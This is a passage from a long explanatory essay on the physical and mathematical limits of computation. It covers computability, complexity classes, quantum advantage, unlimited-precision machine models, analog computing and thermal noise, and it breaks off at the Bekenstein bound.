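# Physical limits on computation and what they leave for better algorithms to gain

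## What is the difference between computable and physically possible?

Computation has both mathematical and physical limits. Mathematicians have proved that some problems cannot be solved by any step-by-step method, however long it runs. Physics adds further limits because a real computer holds a finite amount of information, takes time over each step and gives off heat. Many mathematically solvable problems are therefore far beyond any real computer. Present computers also fall short of what physics allows, so a problem they cannot solve now may be solvable with a better machine, or with a better method on the same machine.

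### Algorithms and computable functions

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that produces a result in a finite number of steps and requires no insight from whoever follows it. Long multiplication is an example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) also requires that a person with only paper and pencil be able, at least in principle, to carry out the method. In 1936, when the logicians Alan Turing and Alonzo Church wrote on the subject, the word "computer" referred to a clerk who did calculations.

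A Turing machine, Turing's idealised model of a clerk, has a tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules that determines each move. A universal Turing machine reads another machine's rules from its tape and simulates that machine, roughly as a modern processor runs a program.

A function pairs every possible input with one output, whether or not there is a method for finding that output. It is computable if some algorithm, given unlimited time and memory, produces the right output for every input. Most functions are not computable, because there are more functions than programs. Programs are finite texts, so they can all be put in a numbered list. Cantor proved in 1874 that no such list can contain all the real numbers, and the infinite digits of each real number define a function from position to digit.

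The standard example of an uncomputable function is the halting function, which is 1 if a given program eventually stops on a given input and 0 if it runs forever. Suppose some program H computed it. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program stops when given its own text. If it does, D runs forever, and if it doesn't, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore stops exactly when it does not stop. This contradiction means that H cannot exist, however fast the chip.

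The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out that real computers match a universal Turing machine only until they run out of time or memory. The usual unit of memory is the bit, which is either 0 or 1. The usual unit of numerical work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers, which a computer stores as a limited string of digits plus an exponent. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

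### Polynomial and exponential time

Complexity theorists study how the number of steps an algorithm takes grows with the size of its input, n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its step count grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n^3, and in exponential time if the count grows like a constant raised to the power n, such as 2^n. At n = 100, n^3 is a million and 2^n is about 1.3 × 10^30. A machine that took 10^18 steps a second would need a trillionth of a second to run n^3 steps and about 40,000 years to run 2^n.

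Extra hardware helps little when the work grows exponentially. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), Aaronson considers a machine with 10^20 processors. A single processor could do anything that machine can, given 10^20 times as long. If the work doubles with each additional variable, the machine can handle only about 66 more variables than a single processor can in the same time.

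P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. An example is deciding whether a logical formula with n variables is true for some assignment of true and false to those variables. Checking one assignment is quick, but there are 2^n possible assignments. This problem is NP-complete, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has proved whether P equals NP, but most researchers expect that it does not.

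People often treat P as a synonym for "feasible". In *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026) looked for a rigorous argument for this convention and concluded that the available ones make it plausible but not necessary. One objection is that P contains problems that need n^100 steps. They reply with the empirical observation that once someone finds a polynomial-time algorithm for a problem of real interest, the exponent tends to fall. One of their examples is linear programming, the task of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The simplex method of 1947 can take on the order of 2^n steps. The ellipsoid method reduced this to n^4, and later methods to n^3.5, n^3, n^2.5 and now about n^2.38. At n = 1,000, going from n^4 to n^2.38 cuts the number of steps by a factor of roughly 70,000, ignoring the constants and the data-length factor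 in such formulas.

Knowing whether a problem is in P doesn't settle whether a machine can solve it for a particular input, though. An n^3 algorithm on an input of size 10^12 takes 10^36 steps, which would take the machine running 10^18 steps a second longer than the age of the universe. A 2^n algorithm at n = 30 takes about a billion steps, which a laptop can finish in seconds.

### The Church-Turing thesis and its physical relatives

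In its original, mathematical form, the Church-Turing thesis says that a Turing machine can compute every function that a person could work out by an algorithm, given unlimited paper and time. The thesis links an informal idea to an exact one, and Turing doubted that anyone could prove it. He described the status of a closely related claim as "something between a theorem and a definition". Still, the evidence for the thesis is good. Church's definition of computability looked very different from Turing's, but the same functions are computable under both, and under other definitions of the period. Nobody has found a counterexample since.

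That thesis concerns what a human clerk can calculate. In 1985, David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram independently proposed versions of a thesis about physical systems. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, state it as the claim that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy. Robin Gandy, a student of Turing's, had already developed part of an argument for it. He took as axioms that a machine's parts have a minimum size and its signals have a maximum speed, and proved that a Turing machine can calculate the behaviour of any device that satisfies them.

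The proposed exceptions fall outside the axioms. Some rely on exact real numbers. Another, from István Németi and colleagues, relies on general relativity. A computer stays on Earth, runs a program indefinitely, and sends a signal if the program halts. Its user flies into a rotating black hole, where time dilation compresses the computer's endless future into a finite stretch of the user's own time. If no signal has arrived by the end of that stretch, the user knows that the program never halts, and has learned a value of the halting function. The physics may be consistent, but the computer needs unlimited memory and energy, so the scheme is not physically realisable with finite matter, energy, time and precision. Copeland and Shagrir see "not a shred of evidence" that the actual universe violates even the strongest physical thesis they consider, but they also think it premature to assert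 that the thesis is true.

The extended Church-Turing thesis is about speed. In Andrew Yao's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses, if any hardware device computes a function in time T(n), a Turing machine can compute it in time T(n)^k for some fixed k. Yao concluded that if the thesis holds, anyone who wants more efficient computers need only improve the engineering of present designs.

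Quantum computing casts doubt on the extended form but not on the other two. The state of n quantum bits, or qubits, takes 2^n numbers to describe. An ordinary computer can keep track of those numbers, so a quantum computer can't compute any function that a Turing machine can't, but tracking them may take exponential time. Peter Shor's quantum algorithm factors whole numbers in polynomial time, which no published classical algorithm does. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) write in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* that quantum computation may change what is efficiently computable without changing what is computable.

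Nobody has proved that classical machines cannot catch up with quantum ones. Ladha and colleagues explain that a proof is unlikely to come soon because it would also settle a famous open problem by showing that P differs from PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The evidence for a quantum advantage so far comes from experiments. In random circuit sampling, a quantum processor runs a random sequence of operations and returns strings of bits with approximately the probabilities that quantum mechanics predicts. Google did this with 53 qubits in 2019. Other researchers later reproduced the result on classical machines, and the best estimates are that calculating a single output probability takes 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP. Nobody has simulated the larger experiments that followed, which now reach 98 qubits. In *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, Hangleiter (2026)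 concludes from this record that quantum computers have already outperformed classical ones on this one, nearly useless, task. Fewer than half of the colleagues he polled informally agreed.

Their caution has some basis. As *Experimentally Testable Quantum Advantage in Shallow Circuits* (2026) stresses, these experiments are compared with the best known classical methods, not with a proved lower bound on all classical computation, and classical methods improve. In *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) used eight graphics processors to sample two instances of a newer kind of experiment, which its proposers had run on IBM quantum hardware. Their samples were of higher quality than the quantum machine's and took comparable or less time. Kalai (2026) goes further in *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical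 States*, holding that computationally superior quantum computers are impossible in principle. Kalai conjectures that whenever two physical qubits are entangled, noise affects both together at a rate comparable to that of a direct two-qubit operation, which would be a serious obstacle to error correction. The conjecture is open, and present devices could test it.

So the extended thesis is probably false, but the known exceptions are narrow. Aaronson stresses that nobody knows whether quantum computers can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. For blind search through N candidates, a quantum computer provably needs about √N queries. With 2^n candidates, that is about 2^(n/2) queries, which is far fewer than 2^n but still grows exponentially with n.

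### A table of perfect Go moves

For any task, we can ask whether a function that solves it exists, whether an algorithm computes that function, and whether a machine could run that algorithm. The board game Go shows how much the answers can differ.

A full-size board has 19 × 19 = 361 points, each empty, black or white, which allows 3^361 or about 1.7 × 10^172 arrangements. Imagine a table that lists the best move for each. The table is finite and perfectly definite: if the rules rule out endless repetition, one can reason backwards from the finished games to the best move in every position. (Where the rules forbid the return of any earlier position, the best move can depend on the history of the game, and the full table is larger still.)

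An algorithm for perfect play exists too. Any finite table is computable, since a program can contain it. A short program could also find the best move by trying every continuation to the end of the game. With about 250 choices per move and 150 moves per game, it would have to try around 10^360 lines of play.

No machine could hold the table or finish the search. Only 1.2 per cent of the arrangements are legal, but that still leaves 2 × 10^170 entries. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so at one entry per atom the table would fill some 10^90 universes. Counting rotations and reflections of the board as a single entry reduces the total by a factor of eight at most.

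Strong Go programs nevertheless run on ordinary hardware. They instead compute a good move for the current position, with no guarantee that it is the best. A professional game lasts about 211 moves, so a program that played a billion such games would need to choose moves for only around 2 × 10^11 positions.

Physics rules out storing the table or searching exhaustively, but it has not ruled out a compact program that plays Go perfectly. A table of the squares of all the whole numbers up to 10^172 would also be too large to store, yet a few lines of code can compute any entry. Whether Go has a shortcut of that kind is unknown. Theorists have proved that deciding who wins on an n × n board under Japanese rules takes exponential time as n grows, but this does not determine how long it takes at n = 19.

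### Present cost, least cost and the room between them

To find out how much room a task leaves for improvement, one needs its cost. To a first approximation:

cost of a computation ≈ (number of operations × physical cost of each operation) + cost of moving data

The cost can be in joules or in seconds, though for time the sum is rougher, because machines perform many operations at once and move data while they calculate. Whatever the unit, a ceiling on improvement follows:

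maximum gain = present cost ÷ least possible cost

Suppose a task now takes 10^20 operations, and someone has proved that no algorithm can do it in fewer than 10^14. If arithmetic accounts for nearly all the energy used, better software on the same hardware can reduce that energy by at most a factor of a million. At an assumed trillionth of a joule per operation, the energy would fall from 10^8 joules, about 28 kilowatt-hours, to 100 joules. Getting below 100 joules would require hardware that uses less energy per operation. If such hardware cut the energy per operation by a factor of 100, the combined reduction would be a factor of 10^8.

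Algorithms change the number of operations, and hardware changes how much time and energy each one takes. Quantum computers blur this division because they offer a different kind of operation, which allows algorithms that no classical machine can run directly. Data movement depends on both software and hardware, and it can invalidate the arithmetic above. Suppose that moving data accounts for a tenth of a task's present energy use and a new algorithm leaves that part unchanged. Then even a million-fold cut in operations reduces the total energy use by less than a factor of ten. Ulmann and colleagues describe data movement as a growing limit on both speed and energy efficiency in conventional designs, which keep memory and processor apart.

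The minimum computation a task requires is usually the hard number to find. Proved lower bounds are scarce and often weak, and when the true minimum is higher than the proved bound, the ratio overstates the room for improvement. Using the best known algorithm in place of the minimum can understate that room, because someone may find a better algorithm. A lower bound also applies only to the exact task it was proved for. Finding good Go moves rather than perfect ones, for example, is a different task that takes less computation and has its own minimum.

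## What could a machine do if its numbers had unlimited precision?

Multiplying the number of operations by the resources used per operation gives a sensible total only if all operations use about the same amount. Whether they do depends on precision, the number of bits or digits to which a machine stores, measures or processes a quantity. A pocket calculator can multiply two 8-digit numbers, but no computer on Earth could multiply two numbers of 10^30 digits, because it could not store them. If a theorist counts each multiplication as one step regardless of the number of digits, some problems that seem to need exponential time become easy. If the numbers may also be exact reals, with infinitely many digits, even the halting function becomes computable.

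### Shamir's factoring method

RSA encryption, which Adi Shamir co-invented, is secure only if factoring large numbers is hard. Shamir's *Factoring Numbers in O(log n) Arithmetic Steps* (1977) shows that a machine with unlimited precision could find a factor of n in O(log n) steps, so the number of steps grows at most in proportion to the number of digits in n. The machine has a fixed number of registers, each holding a whole number of any size. In one step it can add, subtract or multiply two of these numbers, or divide one by another and drop the remainder.

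The search for a factor uses factorials. The factorial k! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to k, so n and k! have a common divisor greater than 1 exactly when n has a factor between 2 and k. For example, 91 shares no factor greater than 1 with 6! = 720, but it shares the factor 7 with 7! = 5,040. The machine halves the range of possible k at each trial, so it finds the smallest k that works, which is the smallest prime factor of n, in about log₂ n trials. Each trial takes little computation once the machine has the factorial. The machine finds the remainder when k! is divided by n, which takes three operations, and then applies Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor to n and that remainder, which is smaller than n.

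Computing k! by multiplying 1 × 2 × 3 and so on would take about k steps, which is exponential in the number of digits of k. Shamir instead used the identity

(2m)! = (2m choose m) × (m!)^2

where "2m choose m" is the number of ways to pick m objects out of 2m. For example, 8! = 70 × (4!)^2 = 70 × 576 = 40,320. For an odd number, one extra multiplication is enough, as in 9! = 9 × 8!. After about log₂ k halvings only 1! remains, and the machine needs one binomial coefficient, such as the 70 above, for each halving.

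It can read these coefficients out of the digits of a single power. Expanding (100 + 1)^4 gives

101^4 = 100^4 + 4 × 100^3 + 6 × 100^2 + 4 × 100 + 1 = 104060401

Split into pairs of digits from the right, 101^4 = 104,060,401 becomes 1, 04, 06, 04, 01, and the middle pair is "4 choose 2" = 6. To extract it, the machine divides by 10,000 and drops the remainder, which leaves 10,406, then divides that by 100 and keeps the remainder, 6. Two digits per coefficient are too few for "10 choose 5" = 252, but 1001^10 has room for three. Computing the power also takes few steps. Squaring 101 gives 10,201, squaring that gives 101^4, and eight more squarings give 101^1024.

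Shamir worked in binary, with blocks n bits wide. One chain of squarings then produces all the powers needed for the successive halvings, so computing a factorial takes O(log n) steps and the search takes O(log² n). Shamir reduced the total to O(log n) by testing whether n divides k!, which takes fewer steps than finding a common divisor, and by reusing results from one trial in the next. A simpler version for teaching, in Miltzow's *Beyond Bits* (2026), recomputes more and takes O(log³ n) steps, which is still polynomial in the number of digits.

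The largest number the method uses, (2^n + 1)^n, has about n^2 bits, where n is the number to be factored and not its length. Encryption keys commonly use an n of 2,048 bits, or about 10^616, for which the method would need a register of some 10^1233 bits. If every one of the 10^80 atoms in the observable universe held one bit, the method could factor numbers of up to about 40 digits, which ordinary software can factor in seconds.

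Repeated squaring makes the numbers grow so fast because each squaring doubles the length. Starting from 2, k squarings give 2^(2^k), which has 2^k + 1 bits. Thirty squarings produce a number of a billion bits, and 266 produce one with more bits than the universe has atoms. At a billion squarings a second, all 266 would take less than a microsecond. But if every operation on a bit is counted, the last squaring alone takes more than 10^80 operations. Shamir likewise concluded that the method does not show that a Turing machine can factor in polynomial time, since it needs exponentially many bit operations.

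### Every PSPACE problem in polynomial time

A machine that could do arithmetic on numbers of any length in one step could quickly solve problems much harder than factoring. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, with no limit on time. It contains all of NP, because an algorithm can check candidate proofs one after another in the same memory. A typical hard problem in PSPACE is to decide, for a given logical formula, whether there is a value of the first variable such that, for every value of the second, there is a value of the third, and so on, that makes the formula true. This resembles deciding whether the first player in a game can force a win.

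In 1979 Arnold Schönhage published a method that, by Aaronson's account, solves every PSPACE problem in polynomial time on a machine that can add, subtract, multiply, divide and round down real numbers in one step each. The method packs exponentially many bits into a single number, so each arithmetic operation works on exponentially many cases at once, and rounding extracts the answer at the end. Conradi (2026) gives a different account in *Dynamic Quadtrees and the Real-RAM*, saying that rounding alone lets the machine solve every NP problem in polynomial time, but that PSPACE requires other additions to the machine.

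Machines that handle only whole numbers of unlimited size have the same power, given suitable instructions. Suppose a machine takes one step to add two numbers, apply a logical operation to all the bits of a number, or shift a number by any distance, which multiplies it by a power of 2. In *Computing with and without arbitrary large numbers*, Brand (2018) proved that the problems this machine can solve in polynomial time are exactly those in PSPACE, whether or not it can also multiply in one step. Brand found that the standard proof, from 1992, was wrong and supplied a new one. According to *Program algebra for random access machine programs* (2020), such machines can also solve every PSPACE problem in polynomial time with multiplication but without shifts or division.

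Division makes a shifting machine far more powerful. Brand gave a machine with both operations one extra input, a number that only had to be large enough. The machine could then recognise, in a constant number of steps, any set whose members a Turing machine can list, including the set of programs that eventually halt. But no algorithm can always find a large enough number, because one that did would solve the halting problem.

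Theorists can keep this power out of their models by limiting each number to a word of about log n bits, roughly as real processors do, or by allowing exact real numbers but forbidding rounding. *Smoothing the gap between NP and ER* (2019) explains that converting between integers and reals is dangerous because a program could multiply two huge integers in one step by turning them into reals, multiplying those, and turning the result back. Miltzow reports that nobody knows a comparable trick on a real-number machine with no access to digits. However, it is easy to break the rule against rounding by accident. Conradi surveyed papers on quadtrees, which store points by repeatedly dividing a square into four, and found ten that treat their inputs as exact reals but also assume rounding or access to individual digits.

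### Answers hidden in a constant

In 1989 Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Stephen Smale proposed a model of computation for numerical problems. A Blum-Shub-Smale machine adds, subtracts, multiplies, divides and compares exact real numbers in one step each. It has no rounding operation, and it may have a finite set of real constants built in. *On the Complexity of Numerical Analysis* (Allender, Bürgisser and colleagues, 2005) interprets the model as describing what would be feasible if infinite precision required no extra resources.

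If 0 and 1 are the only constants, the machine's advantage on ordinary yes-or-no problems comes from being able to do one task efficiently. Given a short list of additions, subtractions and multiplications that starts from 1, it must decide whether the final number is positive. Repeated squaring can make that number far too long to write out, as in Miltzow's example 2^(2^a) − 3^(2^b) − 5^(2^c). Nobody knows an efficient general method for an ordinary computer, but Allender and colleagues proved that the task belongs to the counting hierarchy, a part of PSPACE, and they suspect that it is easier still. So a machine that has large numbers but cannot round is probably less powerful than Schönhage's.

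A machine can do much more with an arbitrary real constant, because the constant's digits can store answers. For example, if all programs are numbered, the k-th binary digit of a constant between 0 and 1 can be 1 if the k-th program halts and 0 if it doesn't. To read the first digit, the machine checks whether the constant is at least 1/2. If so, the digit is 1 and the machine subtracts 1/2. It then doubles what is left, which brings the next digit to the front. After k rounds, it can output whether the k-th program halts, using only comparison and arithmetic. This method reads one digit at a time, whereas rounding would let the machine jump to a digit exponentially far along.

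Complexity theorists call such stored help "advice". P/poly is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time with one polynomially long piece of advice for each input length. Allender and colleagues explain that, in polynomial time, Blum-Shub-Smale machines with arbitrary constants can solve every problem in P/poly, and only problems that an algorithm with advice can solve using polynomial memory. P/poly includes some problems that no Turing machine can solve, because the advice need not be computable.

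In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag found the same effect in recurrent neural networks, where each unit's output feeds back into the network at the next time step. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. With fixed rational weights, these networks are equivalent to Turing machines, but with fixed real weights they can compute functions that no Turing machine can (Broersma, Stepney and Wendin, *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices*, 2017).

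A single weight w can hold an endless list of answers as digits in base 4, with 3 for "yes" and 1 for "no". The list "yes, no" becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. To read the first answer, a unit computes 4w − 2, which is 5/4, and clips it to 1, meaning "yes". If the first answer were "no", the result would be zero or less and the unit would output 0. Other units compute 4w minus the first digit, which leaves 1/4, the code for the remaining answer, and the process repeats.

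Each round also multiplies any error in w by four. If w is wrong by one millionth, the error reaches about 0.26 by the tenth answer, more than the 1/4 gap between the codes for "yes" and "no". Every digit must therefore be right. If the list contains the values of the halting function, no algorithm can calculate those digits, so the builder would have to find the weight ready-made in nature. Today's networks, including transformers, store each weight in at most a few dozen bits.

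A later proposal avoids infinitely precise weights. Cabessa and Siegelmann proved in 2011 that networks with rational weights that change over time can be as powerful as those with fixed real weights. Broersma and colleagues object that the network receives these changes as input, in the form of ever more precise numbers, rather than computing them itself, so the uncomputable information still has to come from outside the network.

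### What remains when precision is finite

Analog computers are a good test of these ideas because they represent numbers by continuous quantities such as voltages. Claude Shannon gave the standard mathematical model in 1941. Its units supply constants, add, multiply, or integrate over time. Wiring them together sets up a system of differential equations y′ = p(y), where p is a list of polynomials. For example, an integrator whose input is the negative of its own output produces the decaying curve e^(−t).

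Ulmann and colleagues explain that once an analog machine has to give the right answer despite arbitrarily small disturbances, it loses any extra power and has exactly the power of a Turing machine. Roughly, if a tiny change in a constant cannot alter the answer, a nearby fraction can replace the constant, and a Turing machine can calculate with fractions.

The converse is that an imperfect analog machine can still do everything a Turing machine does. Bournez, Graça and Pouly (2012) showed this in *Turing machines can be efficiently simulated by the General Purpose Analog Computer*. They encoded the tape on either side of the head as two fractions, so that moving the head shifts the digits. Extracting a digit would normally require rounding, which jumps from one whole number to the next, but Shannon's units produce only smooth curves. They therefore approximated the jumps with steep smooth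 curves. They also left gaps between the permitted codes so that a small error would not turn one symbol into another.

Speed is harder to compare, because clock time does not measure how much work an ideal analog machine does. Running every integrator twice as fast halves the time without changing the calculation. If there is no limit to such acceleration, then, as *Computing with Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations* (2016) points out, a continuous system can solve any computable yes-or-no problem in a constant amount of time. Chen and Huang (2026), in *Bounded Analog Complexity*, give a simple example:

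x′ = (1 − x)(1 + v)^2, v′ = (1 + v)^2, with x and v both starting at 0

The output x reaches 1 at time t = 1, so the system seems to finish an infinitely precise calculation in one second, but v = 1/(1 − t) − 1 grows without limit in that time. Since x = 1 − e^(−v), reducing the error to e^(−r) requires v to grow to r. The ordinary equation z′ = 1 − z reaches the same accuracy in r seconds without any variable that grows without limit.

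A better measure is the length of the path that the variables trace out, which is the same at any speed. In the example, this length grows in proportion to r. *Polynomial Time Corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations of Polynomial Length* (Bournez, Graça and Pouly, 2016) proves that a function is computable in polynomial time exactly when some system of this kind computes it along a path of polynomial length. Chen and Huang have since shown how to make clock time a fair measure again. Their method slows a system down wherever a variable would explode and replaces that variable with others that stay between 0 and 1. The new system computes the same number in a time polynomial in the original's path length and running time.

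Memory also has an analog counterpart, since the number of digits an analog machine must maintain corresponds to the number of tape squares a Turing machine uses. In *The complexity of computing in continuous time*, Blanc and Bournez (2024) proved that a problem is solvable in polynomial space exactly when a numerically stable differential equation can simulate the solution with polynomial precision. Schönhage's method needs exponentially many digits, so by this measure it uses exponential memory. Noise also limits how many voltage levels anyone can tell apart.

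These theorems don't distinguish between polynomial differences in resource use, so an analog machine could still be a thousand times faster than a digital one, or use a thousandth of the energy, without contradicting them.

### The case for computation beyond Turing machines

Some philosophers and computer scientists defend hypercomputation, the computing of functions that no Turing machine can compute. Jack Copeland argues that the Church-Turing thesis is about human clerks and so leaves open what physical systems can do. On this view, only empirical investigation can settle which functions machines can compute. Broersma and colleagues also report a reply by Konstantine Arkoudas, who considers this view a category mistake because a physical process counts as a computation only under some interpretation of its states, and physics does not supply one. That reply seems too strong. Someone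 could fix an interpretation in advance, feed in programs and check the answers, although no finite set of answers would distinguish a true hypercomputer from an ordinary computer with those answers stored in a table.

Mark Hogarth defends hypothetical computers that would not fit into our universe on the grounds that a Turing machine, an accepted idealisation, doesn't fit either. Its tape is endless, and the universe might not last long enough for its calculations. Aaronson answers that theorems about Turing machines generally translate into statements about finite computers. For example, any circuit that solves a certain logic problem at input size 610 provably needs at least 10^125 gates. It is unclear whether claims about hypercomputers have any such finite counterpart. In a popular design, the first step takes one second and each later step takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely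 many steps fit into two seconds. In fewer than 150 steps, a step would be as short as the Planck time, about 5 × 10^(−44) seconds, and most physicists doubt that shorter times have any meaning.

Defenders of real-number hypercomputation appeal to physics. Physicists describe positions, fields and voltages with real numbers, which have infinitely many digits, so a physical quantity would seem to contain infinite information that a machine might exploit. Some equations of physics appear to support this. Ulmann and colleagues mention wave equations with a computable starting state and an uncomputable solution, but they attribute the uncomputability to the same unphysical assumption of unlimited precision.

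Broersma and colleagues reply that this argument confuses the model with the object. Biologists describe the size of a population with a real-valued variable, although a population contains a whole number of animals. Fluid dynamics treats water as continuous, although it consists of molecules. By a theorem of Banach and Tarski, one can cut a mathematical ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size, but nobody expects to do this with a real ball. An equation's success is good evidence for the digits that experiments have tested, but it does not show that the object also has the infinitely many further digits in the mathematics.

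This reply doesn't prove that every physical quantity contains finite information. But even if some quantity had endless digits, a machine would still need to read them. Edwin Beggs and colleagues analysed a range of idealised measuring experiments and found that in each one, the time needed grows exponentially with the number of bits read. They conjecture that the same is true of every measurement under any reasonable physical theory. If reading the n-th bit took 2^n microseconds, the 20th bit would take about a second and the 60th about 36,500 years.

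## How many digits can a physical quantity hold?

The number of digits in a measurement depends on how widely the quantity can vary and on the smallest difference the instrument can detect. A voltmeter that covers 0 to 1 volt and detects differences of a thousandth of a volt has about 1,000 possible readings, which amounts to three decimal digits, or 10 bits. In general,

number of bits = log₂(range ÷ smallest detectable difference)

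Each additional bit requires doubling the quantity's range or halving the smallest difference that can be distinguished. Ten additional bits require a factor of about a thousand, and a hundred require about 10^30. A machine that represents a number by the size of one physical quantity therefore becomes impractical as the number gets longer.

### A race between two particles

Vergis, Steiglitz and Dickinson made this into a theorem in *The Complexity of Analog Computation* (1986). They define an analog computer as a deterministic physical device that represents each variable of a problem by a fixed number of physical quantities, such as the angle of a shaft or the strength of a field. The device has an absolute precision ε, meaning that errors of up to ε in these quantities must not change the answer. Its resources include time, size, mass, energy and the largest value that any of these quantities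 reaches.

One example is a machine that finds the smaller of two whole numbers. Two particles with equal charges start side by side in a uniform electric field, and the mass of each encodes one of the numbers. A particle's travel time is proportional to the square root of its mass, so the lighter one reaches the finish first.

The builder has to choose how the mass depends on the number. If the travel time is proportional to the number itself, at one nanosecond per unit, a race between 64-bit numbers could last more than 580 years, because they can be as large as 1.8 × 10^19. If the travel time is proportional to the number's logarithm, at one second per bit, no race lasts longer than 64 seconds, but the particles for the two largest numbers finish within 8 × 10^(−20) seconds of each other. Telling them apart would take either an exponentially precise clock or an exponentially large machine.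 An ordinary computer compares the two numbers digit by digit from the left, in at most 64 steps.

The theorem shows that no cleverer encoding would help. Let L be the number of bits in the problem's description, and let x be a number in that description. If the number of values x can take grows faster than any polynomial in L, then no polynomial in L can bound the size of the physical quantity that represents x.

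The proof is a counting argument. Suppose the quantity has p components and its size never exceeds L^k. All its values then lie inside a p-dimensional ball of radius L^k, whose volume is proportional to L^(pk). Each value needs its own small ball of diameter ε, or the machine could confuse it with a neighbour. The volume of each small ball does not depend on L, so only polynomially many fit into the large one. A builder could avoid this limit by using more quantities as the numbers get longer, for example 64 particles that are each either heavy or light, but that is a digital encoding.

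The theorem covers only problems that contain long numbers, such as dividing a list of large whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Analog machines can solve some other problems efficiently. For example, one can test whether a path connects two points in a network by building the network from resistive wire, applying a voltage between the points and checking for a steady current. Vergis and colleagues calculated that the time needed grows no faster than E^4, where E is the number of links in the network.

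They also designed a machine of gears and smooth cams for 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem that asks whether a logical formula built from three-variable clauses can be true. 3-SAT involves no long numbers, so counting values does not rule this machine out, and their case against it rests on two conditions. If P differs from NP, and if the extended Church-Turing thesis holds for analog machines when all their resources count and not only time, then the machine must use an exponential amount of some resource, perhaps time or torque. They proved the second condition for analog machines governed by well-behaved differential equations.

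### A pointer as wide as the universe

Even under extremely generous assumptions, a single physical quantity can hold only a few digits. The shortest length that most physicists consider meaningful is the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10^(−35) metres. Aaronson explains that an object confined to a sphere of that diameter would acquire enough energy to collapse into a black hole. A pointer that could move across the whole observable universe, about 8.8 × 10^26 metres, and be read to the nearest Planck length would have about 5 × 10^61 positions. Recording its position would take about 205 bits, which fit into 26 bytes of ordinary memory. Recording the position in all three dimensions would take 77 bytes.

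To hold one of the 2,048-bit numbers common in encryption, such a pointer would need a scale about 10^555 times as wide as the observable universe. Ten pointers of 205 bits each would be enough, because separate quantities can each hold some of the number's digits.

### Thermal noise on a capacitor

Real instruments can measure far fewer digits than the Planck length would allow, often because of heat. The electrons in a conductor move randomly at any temperature above absolute zero, so the voltage across it fluctuates even when no external source drives it.

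A capacitor, which stores electric charge, shows how large the effect is. At voltage V, a capacitor with capacitance C stores an energy of ½CV². Physics fixes the average energy of the random part at ½kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^(−23) joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. Setting ½Cv² equal to ½kT gives the typical size of the fluctuation:

v = √(kT/C)

For a capacitor of one femtofarad (10^(−15) farads) at room temperature, the root-mean-square thermal noise voltage v is about 2 millivolts. A range of 1 volt contains roughly 490 steps of that size, enough to encode about 9 bits.

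Nine bits overstates what a single reading can reliably distinguish, because with steps this narrow, more than half of readings would give the wrong level. Steps ten times as wide reduce the errors to fewer than one in a million readings, but leave only about 50 levels, or 5.6 bits.

A further bit requires fluctuations half as large, which takes four times the capacitance and therefore four times the energy to charge it. Doubling the voltage range also adds one bit, but it quadruples the energy too, because the energy depends on V². Either way,

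energy ≈ kT × 4^(number of bits)

where the energy is CV², the amount a supply at voltage V delivers when it charges the capacitor. Cooling helps slowly: a single extra bit means going from room temperature to about 75 kelvin, or −198 °C. One can also average many independent readings, but each further bit takes four times as many, so the cost is then in time.

### When analog storage is cheaper

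A digital memory cell can use the same one-femtofarad capacitor but distinguish only two levels, 0 and 1 volt, with the boundary halfway between them. Noise would have to reach almost 250 times its typical size to change the bit. This leaves most of the capacitor's capacity for information unused, but storing another bit takes only one more cell. The table compares the two methods at room temperature, using the formula above for the analog capacitor and one femtojoule (10^(−15) joules) for each digital cell.

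| Bits stored | One analog capacitor | Digital cells |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.27 femtojoules | 8 femtojoules |
| 16 | 18,000 femtojoules | 16 femtojoules |
| 32 | 0.08 joules | 32 femtojoules |
| 64 | 1.4 × 10^18 joules | 64 femtojoules |

The last analog entry is the energy a one-gigawatt power station produces in about 45 years. With these figures, analog storage uses less energy than digital storage up to about 10 bits, or up to about 7 bits with the wider steps that make single readings reliable. A digital cell that used less energy would lower this crossover.

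Analog machines can also need less hardware for arithmetic. Joining two wires adds their currents, whereas a digital adder needs many transistors. Ulmann and colleagues, several of whom work for the analog-computer maker anabrid, say these machines are fast mainly because they don't fetch stored instructions and all their parts work at once. Some recent analog chips run a million times faster than the process they model, so they can solve a system of differential equations in microseconds. The advantage is greatest for tasks that need only a few bits of precision and few sequential steps.

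The number of steps matters because analog errors accumulate. If each of 100 successive steps adds an independent error of 2 millivolts, the typical total is 20 millivolts, and a 1-volt signal loses more than three of its nine bits. A digital circuit restores the voltage to 0 or 1 volt after each step, which removes small errors before they add up. Ivan Deutsch (2020) points out in *Harnessing the Power of the Second Quantum Revolution* that every digital computer is physically an analog device whose designers have grouped a continuous range of voltages into two classes. He proposes treating precision as a resource and warns that machines very sensitive to noise may need an exponential amount of it.

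### The Bekenstein bound

Adding cells has a limit as well, although a very distant one. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived an upper bound on the information in any isolated system whose own gravity is weak. If the system has total energy E and fits inside a sphere of radius R, then

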